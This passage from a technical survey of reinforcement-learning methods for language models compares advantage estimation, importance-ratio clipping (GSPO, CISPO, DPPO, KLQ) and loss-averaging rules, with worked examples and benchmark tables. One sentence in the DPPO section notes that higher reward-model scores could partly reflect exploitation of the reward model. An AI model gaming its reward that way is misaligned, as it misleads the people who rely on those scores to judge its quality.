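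In this example, "It is Paris" is a single turn with a score of 1 and no KL penalty. The predictions of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 average 0.625, so the bracketed terms are 0.125, 0.125, 0.025 and −0.275. If the turn's advantage is 0.5 and $\alpha = 1$, the combined advantages are 0.625, 0.625, 0.525 and 0.225. These are the usual $\lambda = 1$ advantages plus 0.125. The added 0.125 depends on predictions for later prefixes, so it isn't a true baseline.

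Chen and colleagues compared ways of combining the advantages on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and task rewards. Both combinations used $\alpha = 3$.

| Advantage used by the policy | Value model learns | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Token | turn and token values | 67.4% |
| Turn | turn and token values | 59.8% |
| Turn plus token | turn and token values | 55.0% |
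| Turn plus centred token | turn and token values | 72.8% |
| Token | token values | 44.8% |
| Turn | turn values | 68.0% |

When the value model learned both kinds of value, simply adding the two advantages did worst, and centring the token part added 17.8 points. The table also shows that the comparison between token and turn advantages depends on what the value model learned. Token advantages scored 7.6 points higher than turn advantages when it learned both kinds of value, but 23.2 points lower when it learned only the kind in use.

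VETTA had the highest overall success rate on all four agent benchmarks in the paper. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, its success rate with sparse rewards was 84.9%, compared with 78.1% for PPO with turn-level actions and 35.4% for PPO with token-level actions. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the figures were 52.2%, 50.7% and 40.6%. Turn-level actions thus account for most of the improvement over token-level PPO on these two benchmarks. The reported error margins come from repeated sampling of one trained model, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

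### A token-level alternative to PPO

Researchers have also tried to improve on PPO while keeping tokens as actions. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, propose a method, KLQ, that makes direct use of the KL penalty at each token. It defines the value of choosing token $y_t$ as

$$Q_\theta(s_t, y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + V_\theta(s_t)$$

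This relation holds for the best policy under the KL penalty, and KLQ imposes it throughout training. This lets KLQ train the policy and the value model together with a single squared-error loss and no clipping.

The running example shows how close KLQ is to PPO. With $\beta = 0.1$, " Paris" has a log-ratio of 0.5 and a prefix value of 0.6, so $Q$ is 0.65. The value of the next prefix is 0.9, which leaves an error of 0.25, the same one-step error as in PPO. KLQ adds later errors with $\lambda = 0.95$, as GAE does, which brings the total to 0.345 and makes the training target for $Q$ 0.65 + 0.345 = 0.995. On the first update, the policy part of the gradient is therefore PPO's gradient times a constant. On later updates, the error shrinks as $Q$ approaches its target, which limits the change in the policy. Brown and colleagues prove a more general equivalence with a version of PPO that penalises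 distance from the previous policy.

The KLQ experiments used 1-billion-parameter models and learned preference rewards on TL;DR and HH. KLQ matched PPO on the training objective and took about the same time. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every KL coefficient tested, but each comparison used only 32 prompts, and the plots show only 80% confidence intervals.

KLQ performed at or near its best with $\lambda = 0.95$. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments on the same kinds of data, PPO did best with $\lambda = 1$. Brown and colleagues take this difference as a sign that bootstrapping can help when there is only one response per prompt. They didn't compare KLQ with RLOO or any other response-level method.

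## Probability ratios and clipping for tokens and for whole responses

The token-level and response-level gradients agree on fresh samples, but PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. From the second step on, the responses come from an older policy than the one PPO is updating. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each response by how much more probable it has become:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\, f(y)\right], \qquad \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t$$

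Suppose the old policy named Paris in 50% of its responses and the current policy names it in 75%. A batch from the old policy contains too few responses that name Paris, so each of them gets a weight of 1.5 and every other response gets a weight of 0.5.

The exact weight for a response is therefore the product of its token ratios, while PPO weights each token only by its own ratio $\rho_t$. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show what this leaves out. If a token's advantage depends only on the prefix and the token itself, its exact weight is the product of the ratios up to that token:

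$$c_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \rho_k = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1, \dots, y_{t-1} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1, \dots, y_{t-1} \mid x)} \cdot \rho_t$$

The fraction is the factor by which the probability of reaching the prefix has changed. Suppose training has raised the probability of "It is" from 0.5 to 0.75, and the probability of " Paris" after it from 0.6 to 0.66. PPO gives " Paris" a weight of 1.1, but the exact weight is 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65, because the current policy also reaches "It is" 1.5 times as often.

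Later ratios drop out of $c_t$ because their product averages 1 over the old policy's continuations. If the advantage is based on the observed score, it depends on the continuation, and the exact weight is the full product of ratios. Zhang and colleagues use GRPO's advantages in their experiments, so their proof doesn't strictly cover the method they trained.

### The first-order argument

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a December paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, explain when token ratios are good enough. Their derivation covers methods without a value model. Write each ratio as $1 + \delta_t$. Then

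$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 + \delta_t) = 1 + \sum_{t} \delta_t + \sum_{i<j} \delta_i \delta_j + \dots$$

When the two policies are close, every $\delta_t$ is small, and products of two or more of them are even smaller. Dropping those products from the expanded response ratio leaves $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$, whose gradient is the sum of the token ratios' gradients. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the response-level one.

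How close the policies must be depends on the length of the response. Here is a response of 200 tokens that all have the same ratio:

| Ratio of every token | First-order approximation | Exact product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0001 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.0001 |
| 1.001 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.001 |
| 1.01 | 3.00 | 7.32 | 1.01 |

In the last row, every token's ratio is well within PPO's margin of 0.2, so PPO clips nothing and gives each token a weight of 1.01. The whole response, however, has become 7.3 times as probable. Each neglected product of two $\delta$s is only 0.0001, but there are 19,900 pairs, and together they add 1.99 to the response's ratio.

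In practice, token ratios partly cancel when multiplied, because some are above 1 and others are below. If 100 tokens have a ratio of 1.01 and another 100 have a ratio of 0.99, the product is about 0.99. At any prefix, the ratio averages exactly 1 over next tokens sampled from the old policy. A steady drift like the one in the table is most likely in responses with large advantages, because the updates push all their tokens' probabilities in the same direction.

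Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error of the approximation. Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any prefix, which is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the true improvement falls short of the token-level estimate by at most

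$$2T(T-1)\,D^2$$

To keep this below 0.1, $D$ can be at most about 0.001 for 200 tokens and 0.0001 for 2,000, so the safe distance shrinks as responses get longer. These limits are for the worst case, and training usually works with much larger changes.

The exact product avoids this error but is very noisy. If the token ratios are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the product has a variance of $1.01^{200} - 1 \approx 6.3$ for 200 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000. A few responses would then dominate every batch. The product up to token $t$ is less noisy because it leaves out the later ratios. Zhang and colleagues use this partial product with a clipping range that widens with $\sqrt{t}$. On competition mathematics with a Python tool, their method scored higher on average than GRPO and GSPO with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters.

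### GSPO: one ratio per response

In July 2025, five months before its analysis of token-level objectives, the Qwen team had argued that token ratios were a mistake. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, proposed a method, GSPO, that gives each response a single ratio:

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \rho_t\right)$$

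The whole-response ratio starts as the exact product of the token ratios, on the principle that the correction should apply to the same unit as the reward. Taking the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, turns this product into the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without the root, a few tokens could change the ratio drastically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges.

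GSPO puts $s$ into PPO's clipped objective together with GRPO's advantage $A$. When clipping doesn't apply, the gradients for one response are

$$\text{GSPO: } \frac{A}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} s\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t), \qquad \text{GRPO: } \frac{A}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

GSPO thus gives every token of a response the same weight, and clipping removes either the whole response or none of it.

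The geometric mean of many token ratios stays very close to 1, so GSPO needs a much narrower clipping range. Zheng and colleagues used 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. If the 200-token response with ratios of 1.01 has a positive advantage, GSPO removes the gradient from the whole response, while PPO keeps it for every token. GSPO's upper limit still allows larger changes in longer responses. The probability of a 200-token response can rise by about 8%, while that of a 10,000-token response can rise 55-fold.

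*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two mistakes that one can detect by logging the clipped fraction. The first is using a token-level range of ±0.2 with GSPO, which clips almost nothing and leaves the policy with no effective limit. The second is forgetting the $T$-th root, which causes almost everything to be clipped and the gradient to vanish.

In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B with rewards from an automatic verifier and four updates per batch. GSPO reached higher training accuracy than a tuned GRPO with the same amount of computation, and it did better on mathematics and programming benchmarks, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The Qwen team also used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

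The theoretical case for GSPO is weaker than these results. Zheng and colleagues argue that a token ratio can't correct the distribution and only adds noise, because it uses a single sample from each next-token distribution. But an importance weight is correct on average even with one sample, and the noise averages out over a batch. The ratio of a whole response also uses only one sample of that response.

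The geometric mean isn't the exact correction either, as Zhang and colleagues point out. In the example, the exact weight is 7.3 and GSPO's is 1.01. GSPO's ratio is usually so close to 1 that it hardly reweights anything. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this by removing the ratio as a weight and keeping only the rule for dropping responses. On mathematics with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. GSPO's benefit therefore seems to come from which responses it drops.

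### CISPO: clipping the weight

GSPO discards more tokens than PPO, while CISPO (clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimisation) discards none. The Chinese company MiniMax introduced CISPO in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) after finding that GRPO failed to teach its model long reasoning. The researchers traced the problem to words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", at which the reasoning often changes direction. The base model gave these words low probabilities, so their ratios rose quickly, and clipping excluded them from all but the first of the 16 updates on each batch.

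The ratio measures relative change, so rare tokens reach the clipping limit after smaller absolute changes in probability. A token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.013 has a ratio of 1.3 and loses its gradient if its advantage is positive, while a token that starts at 0.9 can't have a ratio above about 1.11.

CISPO caps the importance weight and then treats it as a fixed number:

$$\text{sg}\big[\min(\rho_t,\, 1 + \varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big]\, A_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

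The operator sg, for stop-gradient, tells the software not to differentiate the expression inside it. The table gives the factor that multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ when both methods use a margin of 0.2:

| Advantage | Ratio | PPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The cap biases the gradient but limits the noise from large ratios. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) points out that PPO's clipping also introduces bias.

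MiniMax compared the methods on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-32B. CISPO beat GRPO on AIME 2024 and matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, in half as many training steps. When MiniMax extended M1's responses towards 80,000 tokens, the ends of some became garbled, and the researchers lowered CISPO's cap as one of several remedies. MiniMax kept CISPO for its next generation of models, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

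Qi and colleagues address the same problem with rare tokens in Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which limits the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio. DPPO drops a token when its probability has moved too far in the direction its advantage favours. In their example, a token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, although its probability changes by only about 0.01. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 changes by 0.19, but its ratio of 0.81 is inside the usual clipping range.

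DPPO is one of the few methods of this kind that has been tested on learned preference rewards. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on one preference dataset and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HH, the dialogue dataset used in *Back to Basics*. In both cases, DPPO raised the reward model's score faster than GRPO and to a higher final level. The higher scores could partly reflect exploitation of the reward model, but the Qwen3 model also had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.

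### A direct comparison on agent tasks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARLArena*, compared the methods on multi-turn tasks, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and task-completion rewards. They tuned each method's settings separately. Besides GSPO and CISPO, they tested SAPO, which reduces a token's weight smoothly as its ratio moves away from 1. The table gives success rates in percent. ALFWorld is a set of simulated household tasks. In the last column, an AIME problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct.

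| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | AIME with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.4 | 57.7 | 83.9 | 50.0 |
| GSPO | 78.6 | 72.5 | 82.2 | 51.3 |
| CISPO | 54.4 | 54.7 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| SAPO | 25.2 | 52.1 | 30.3 | 45.0 |

GSPO did much better than GRPO on two tasks and about equally well on the other two. CISPO and SAPO learned fastest at first, but on ALFWorld both collapsed around step 130.

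Most of the damage came from responses with negative advantages that the policy had already made much less probable. Wang and colleagues therefore dropped any such response once its average log-ratio had fallen too far. With this rule, success on ALFWorld rose to 78.9% for CISPO and 76.9% for SAPO, about the same as for GSPO. Since CISPO still used token-level weights, this again suggests that GSPO does well because it drops whole responses.

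Qi and colleagues found the same cause in a smaller test. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should reach almost 100% accuracy. Training collapsed both with CISPO and with policy gradients that used token ratios without clipping. It became stable once they blocked tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had fallen by 0.5 or more. These tokens have a ratio of at most 0.5, so ordinary PPO would drop them, while CISPO keeps them with a reduced weight. CISPO was designed to keep rare tokens with positive advantages, but its failures seem to come mainly from also keeping tokens with negative advantages whose probability has already fallen sharply.

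### How often clipping acts

Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in the preference training of *Back to Basics*, and removing both the clipping and the ratio did no harm. The small number of gradient steps per batch, the short responses and the dense models all helped keep the first-order approximation accurate.

A low clipping rate doesn't prove that clipping is unnecessary. In Qi and colleagues' test, at most 0.5% of the updates caused the collapse.

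Clipping matters more when responses are long and each batch is reused for multiple updates. In their December experiments, Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a reward of 0 or 1 and up to 32,768 tokens per response. With one update per batch, the plain policy gradient with a correction for software differences was the most stable method. With two or four updates, training without clipping collapsed early. They conclude that CISPO can be unstable for the same reason, although they did not test CISPO, only their own method without clipping.

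Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. They report that after a single update, about 10% of the experts used for the same response were different. The token ratio then partly compares two different networks, so it can jump even if the weights have barely changed. To train this model properly, GRPO needed Routing Replay, which records which experts the model used and forces the same choice during the update. GSPO didn't need it. Routing Replay steadies the ratios, but it trains the model with experts it might no longer choose.

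Older samples also make the approximation worse. In asynchronous training, generation continues while the policy updates, so several versions of the model may write parts of one response. Wang and colleagues studied a simpler case where the model generates larger batches before each round of updates. Success on ALFWorld fell from 60.8% to 52.7% with batches four times as large, and first-attempt accuracy on AIME fell from 27.0% to 19.5% with batches eight times as large.

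### Differences between generation and training software

Ratios can differ from 1 even before the first update. Most projects generate text with fast inference software and compute gradients with separate training software. The two use different numerical routines and sometimes different precision, so identical weights can produce slightly different probabilities. Writing $\mu_{\text{old}}$ for the probabilities during generation, Zheng and colleagues split the full ratio into two factors:

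$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The first factor measures the difference between the generation and training software, and the second measures the change in the policy since generation. If " Paris" had a probability of 0.50 during generation and the training software computes 0.48 with the same weights, the first factor is 0.96. If the training software recomputes the old probabilities and uses only the second factor, the ratio starts at 1 and does not include the software difference.

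The effect can be large enough to make training fail. When MiniMax trained its M1 model, the reward didn't rise until the researchers computed the output layer in 32-bit precision, which raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99. Zheng and colleagues deliberately generated text at 8-bit precision and trained at 16-bit. When they left out the first factor, training quickly collapsed, even with only one update per batch.

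Researchers agree less about which ratio should determine clipping. Zheng and colleagues include both factors in the importance weight but clip only on the second, and their runs were stable with clipping and Routing Replay. In Qi and colleagues' test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training with the same method collapsed. It also collapsed when they changed DPPO to measure movement from the recomputed probabilities. They recommend using the probabilities recorded during generation, which also avoids the recomputation and saves about 25% of the training compute.

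## Averaging the loss over responses of different lengths

The clipped objective uses each token's advantage and probability ratio to compute a loss for that token. The software then combines the thousands of token losses in a batch into a single loss for the optimiser to minimise, a step called loss aggregation. When responses differ in length, the way the losses are combined determines how much each response counts, and it can affect how long the policy's responses become.

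### Four ways to combine the token losses

Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the loss of token $t$ in response $i$, which is the clipped objective with a minus sign. The batch has $B$ responses with lengths $T_1, \dots, T_B$, and $N$ tokens in total. The length limit is $H$. Four rules are in use:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token mean}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \ell_{i,t}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{per-response mean}} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \ell_{i,t}$$

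$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \ell_{i,t}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{fixed length}} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \ell_{i,t}$$

According to Lambert, standard GRPO and some PPO software use the per-response mean. RLOO uses the sum because it treats the whole response as one action.

Suppose a batch contains one response of 10 tokens and one of 100, and the length limit is 100. The rules then give these weights:

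| Rule | Each token of the short response | Each token of the long response | Short response in total | Long response in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token mean | 1/110 ≈ 0.009 | 1/110 ≈ 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Per-response mean | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Fixed length | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Only the per-response mean gives the tokens of the two responses different weights. The other three rules weight all tokens equally, so the long response counts ten times as much as the short one. These three rules differ from each other only by a factor that applies to the whole batch.

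If all responses have the same length, the four rules differ only by a constant factor. OpenAI's 2019 code always sampled a fixed number of tokens, so the choice of rule affected only the size of the updates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, suspect that the habit of dividing by length comes from pretraining, where the software packs text into sequences of a fixed length and so divides by a constant.

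### Which rule matches the policy gradient

The policy gradient is an average over responses of a sum over tokens. With $B$ sampled responses, the estimate is

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} A_{i,t}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

This formula does not divide by the length of a response. On fresh samples, it is exactly the gradient of the sum rule, with the sign reversed because the optimiser minimises the loss. The fixed-length rule divides this gradient by the constant $H$, which the learning rate can offset. Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels constant factors anyway, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient.

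The token mean equals the sum rule divided by the batch's average length, $N/B$. It therefore points in the same direction as the policy gradient for each batch, but its scale changes from batch to batch. If responses become twice as long during training, each token gets half the weight. Adam compensates for slow changes like this one but not for random variation between batches. A batch of unusually short responses produces a larger update, which slightly biases the average gradient. The bias shrinks with larger batches because their average length varies less.

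The weight of each token also depends on which tokens the software counts in $N$. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, divides the summed loss by the number of tokens in the responses to each prompt, then averages over prompts. If responses to one prompt average 1,000 tokens and responses to another average 100, each token for the first prompt gets a tenth of the weight of a token for the second. Dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch would weight all tokens equally.

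### The length bias of the per-response mean

Suppose all tokens of a response share the advantage $A = R - b$, as in GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. On fresh samples, the per-response mean then follows the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{A}{T}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

This is the policy gradient for a task whose reward is $A/T$ instead of $R$, with the baseline held fixed. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a baseline of 0.5, the policy trains on the following rewards:

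| Response | Advantage | Reward that training actually maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10 tokens | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Correct, 100 tokens | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.5 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, 10 tokens | −0.5 | −0.05 |

Training therefore favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones. When the policy can't solve a problem, a longer response reduces the penalty.

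Liu and colleagues identified this bias in GRPO in March 2025. They connected it to the responses of DeepSeek's model R1-Zero, which kept getting longer during training. The loss could account for part of this growth, which many people took as a sign of developing reasoning skills.

In a test of Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained with each method on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 or 0. With both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose, but only with GRPO did they keep growing after the reward had begun to level off. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model given extra pretraining on mathematics also produced longer responses with GRPO than with Dr. GRPO.

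Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. That division changes how much each prompt counts, but it doesn't favour longer or shorter responses to the same prompt. The per-response mean is therefore the more likely cause of the long wrong answers, although the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Length bias in PPO

PPO's written objective has no such bias, but implementations of PPO often do. Liu and colleagues examined the PPO code of five open projects: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided the loss by response length, a practice that predates GRPO. Two of these projects had reported that responses grew longer during PPO training, and some of that growth could also come from the way the loss was divided.

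An accurate value model leaves much less reason to worry that long responses will dominate the gradient, but it does not correct the bias of the per-response mean. In GRPO, all tokens of a wrong 100-token response get the same negative advantage. Suppose instead that PPO uses an accurate value model and $\lambda = 1$, and the response makes its fatal mistake at token 10. The value drops to 0 there, so the remaining 90 tokens have advantages near 0 and contribute little to the gradient under any averaging rule. The per-response mean would still divide the push against the mistake by 100. If the response had stopped right after the mistake, the same push would be ten times as strong.

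The value model has a loss of its own, and averaging that loss within each response also causes a bias. For a given prefix, a squared error weighted by $1/T$ is smallest at

$$V_\phi(s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,G/T \mid s\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,1/T \mid s\,]}$$

This equals the true value only if return and length are unrelated. Suppose half of the responses that start with some prefix are correct and 10 tokens long, and the other half are wrong and 100 tokens long. The true value is 0.5, but the prediction with the lowest loss is 0.05/0.055 ≈ 0.91, because each short response counts ten times as much as each long one. Training on more data wouldn't correct the error. The other three rules avoid it, except that varying batch lengths have a small effect under the token mean.

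### The token mean in DAPO and VAPO

*DAPO* appeared four days before Liu and colleagues' paper and also criticises the per-response mean. It argues that tokens in long responses count too little, so the policy learns too slowly from long responses that reason well and isn't penalised enough for long responses that contain gibberish or repetition. In the DAPO team's runs, the per-response mean led to an unhealthy rise in both response length and the randomness of the policy. The team switched to the token mean.

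The measured gain in accuracy was small. The team started from GRPO, trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with automatically checked answers, and added one change at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| Ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41% |
| Token mean | 42% |
| Dropping prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong | 50% |

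The score is an average over 32 attempts at each of 30 problems. Its standard error can be as large as 1.6 points, so the one-point gain from the token mean could be chance. The team kept the change mainly because training was more stable and response length grew more steadily. By then the recipe already penalised overlong responses, which may have reduced the benefit of the token mean.

Only *VAPO* tests the token mean directly with PPO. Removing it lowered the AIME 2024 score from 60% to 53%. The effect is larger than DAPO's, but VAPO's seven changes depend on one another, and the same loss might help ordinary PPO less.

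### Long responses can dominate an update

Work on agents in 2026 has revived the case for the per-response mean. In *EviRover*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images by zooming in and searching the web. An agent writes more tokens when it searches repeatedly or makes failed attempts, and they see no reason why those responses should count proportionally more in the update.

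They measure the problem with the effective number of responses in a batch:

$$B_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i T_i\right)^2}{\sum_i T_i^2} = \frac{B}{1 + \text{CV}^2}$$

CV is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. If seven responses have 1,000 tokens each and an eighth has 10,000, the eighth accounts for 59% of the weight and the effective number of responses is 2.7. Under the per-response mean, it would be 8.

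The sum and fixed-length rules weight responses in the same proportions as the token mean, so the objection to the token mean applies to them too. The objection is to the noise in the policy gradient estimate. The per-response mean reduces that noise but introduces a bias.

The formula probably overstates the concentration because it is based only on the tokens' weights, and the gradients of a response's tokens point in different directions and partly cancel. If they were uncorrelated and equally large, the summed gradient of a 100-token response would be only $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as large as that of a 10-token response with the same advantage. Under the per-response mean, the short response would have the larger gradient by the same factor, so neither rule would give the two responses equal influence.

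### Centred advantages that are no longer centred

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages of a group add up to zero when each response counts once. Under the token mean, each response counts once per token. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SPO++*, show what the average over tokens then becomes:

$$\frac{\sum_i T_i A_i}{\sum_i T_i} = \frac{\text{Cov}(T, A)}{\bar{T}}$$

$\bar{T}$ is the mean length. Suppose a correct response of 10 tokens has an advantage of 1 and a wrong response of 100 tokens has an advantage of −1. The covariance is −45 and the mean length is 55, so the average token has an advantage of −0.82. Most of the update then lowers the probability of sampled tokens. Fan and colleagues derive the same covariance and add that lowering the probability of tokens that are already likely under the policy tends to make its output more random.

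On fresh samples this imbalance doesn't bias the policy gradient, because shifting all advantages by a constant only changes the baseline. It does add noise. With $g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the constant baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate is

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\, \lVert g \rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g \rVert^2\big]}$$

If $\lVert g \rVert^2$ grows in proportion to length, $b^*$ is the average reward with each response weighted by its number of tokens. In the example, with rewards of 1 and 0, $b^*$ is 10/110 ≈ 0.09, while the unweighted average is 0.5.

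Ruan and colleagues use essentially this correction. They started from a method that has no value model, samples one response per prompt, and uses a running estimate of the prompt's success rate as the baseline. That method whitened the advantages with each response counted once, then averaged the loss over tokens. Their version computes the mean and standard deviation for whitening over tokens instead.

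They tested the change on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, with a 0.8-billion-parameter model and a reward for completing the task. It improved their measure of early learning by 10.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.0 across three paired runs. The runs lasted only ten training steps, so they show faster learning at the start but provide little evidence about the final result.

PPO software that whitens advantages over all the tokens of a minibatch already centres them in this way, provided it also uses the token mean. If it uses the per-response mean instead, the mismatch returns in the other direction.

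Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, propose a different remedy for GRPO. The software takes the token mean separately over the correct and the wrong responses to a prompt. It then weights the two means by the number of responses in each set. If $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, with $N_+$ tokens in total, and the wrong ones have $N_-$ tokens, the loss is

$$\frac{k}{G} \cdot \frac{1}{N_+} \sum_{\text{correct}} \ell_{i,t} + \frac{G-k}{G} \cdot \frac{1}{N_-} \sum_{\text{wrong}} \ell_{i,t}$$

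With rewards of 0 and 1, this rule is the same as the token mean with a token-weighted baseline, up to a factor for each prompt. Both give a token in a correct response $N_-/N_+$ times the weight of a token in a wrong one, with the opposite sign. Unlike the per-response mean, this rule doesn't favour short responses among the correct ones or long responses among the wrong ones.

### Attempts that break into several training samples

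An agent's attempt at a task often becomes several training samples, for example when the agent summarises its history. He et al. point out that a per-response mean over samples gives more weight to attempts that happen to produce more samples. In their example, attempt A has samples of 50 and 100 tokens, attempt B has three samples of 30 tokens, and attempt C has one of 40. The table gives each attempt's share of the total weight.

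| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token mean | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Mean within each sample, then over samples | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Mean within each attempt, then over attempts | 33% | 33% | 33% |

They consider both the token mean and the mean over attempts sound in theory, since neither depends on how the software splits an attempt. In practice, the token mean made the later stages of training unstable when a batch contained many long failed attempts.

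Their comparison used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter coding agent, with tests of the finished code as the reward. With advantages computed per attempt, the highest validation reward was 33.1% with the token mean and 38.2% with the mean over attempts. The policy's randomness also grew more slowly with the mean over attempts. An older version that computed advantages per sample and used the token mean reached 35.0%. Correcting only the advantages coincided with a lower score than the older version's, and the score was higher only when the loss was changed as well.

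### Direct comparisons with GRPO

The GRPO runs in *ARLArena* used the token mean, and Wang and colleagues repeated them with the per-response mean. The table gives success rates in percent, again with four attempts at each AIME problem.

| Task | Token mean | Per-response mean |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.4 | 72.6 |
| WebShop | 57.7 | 51.3 |
| Sokoban | 83.9 | 68.7 |
| AIME | 50.0 | 27.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.8 | 21.6 |

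The token mean did better than the per-response mean on every task except ALFWorld, and by the widest margin on AIME. Wang and colleagues note that the mathematics responses varied most in length, from brief solutions to long chains of reasoning, so the per-response mean distorted their token weights most. The overall averages, 46.2 for the token mean and 39.2 for the per-response mean, mix success rates with game scores, so the results by task are more informative. Their software treats each turn of an agent as a separate response, so on the household and shopping tasks the per-response mean gave equal weight to each turn, whereas He and colleagues' rule gives equal weight to each whole attempt.

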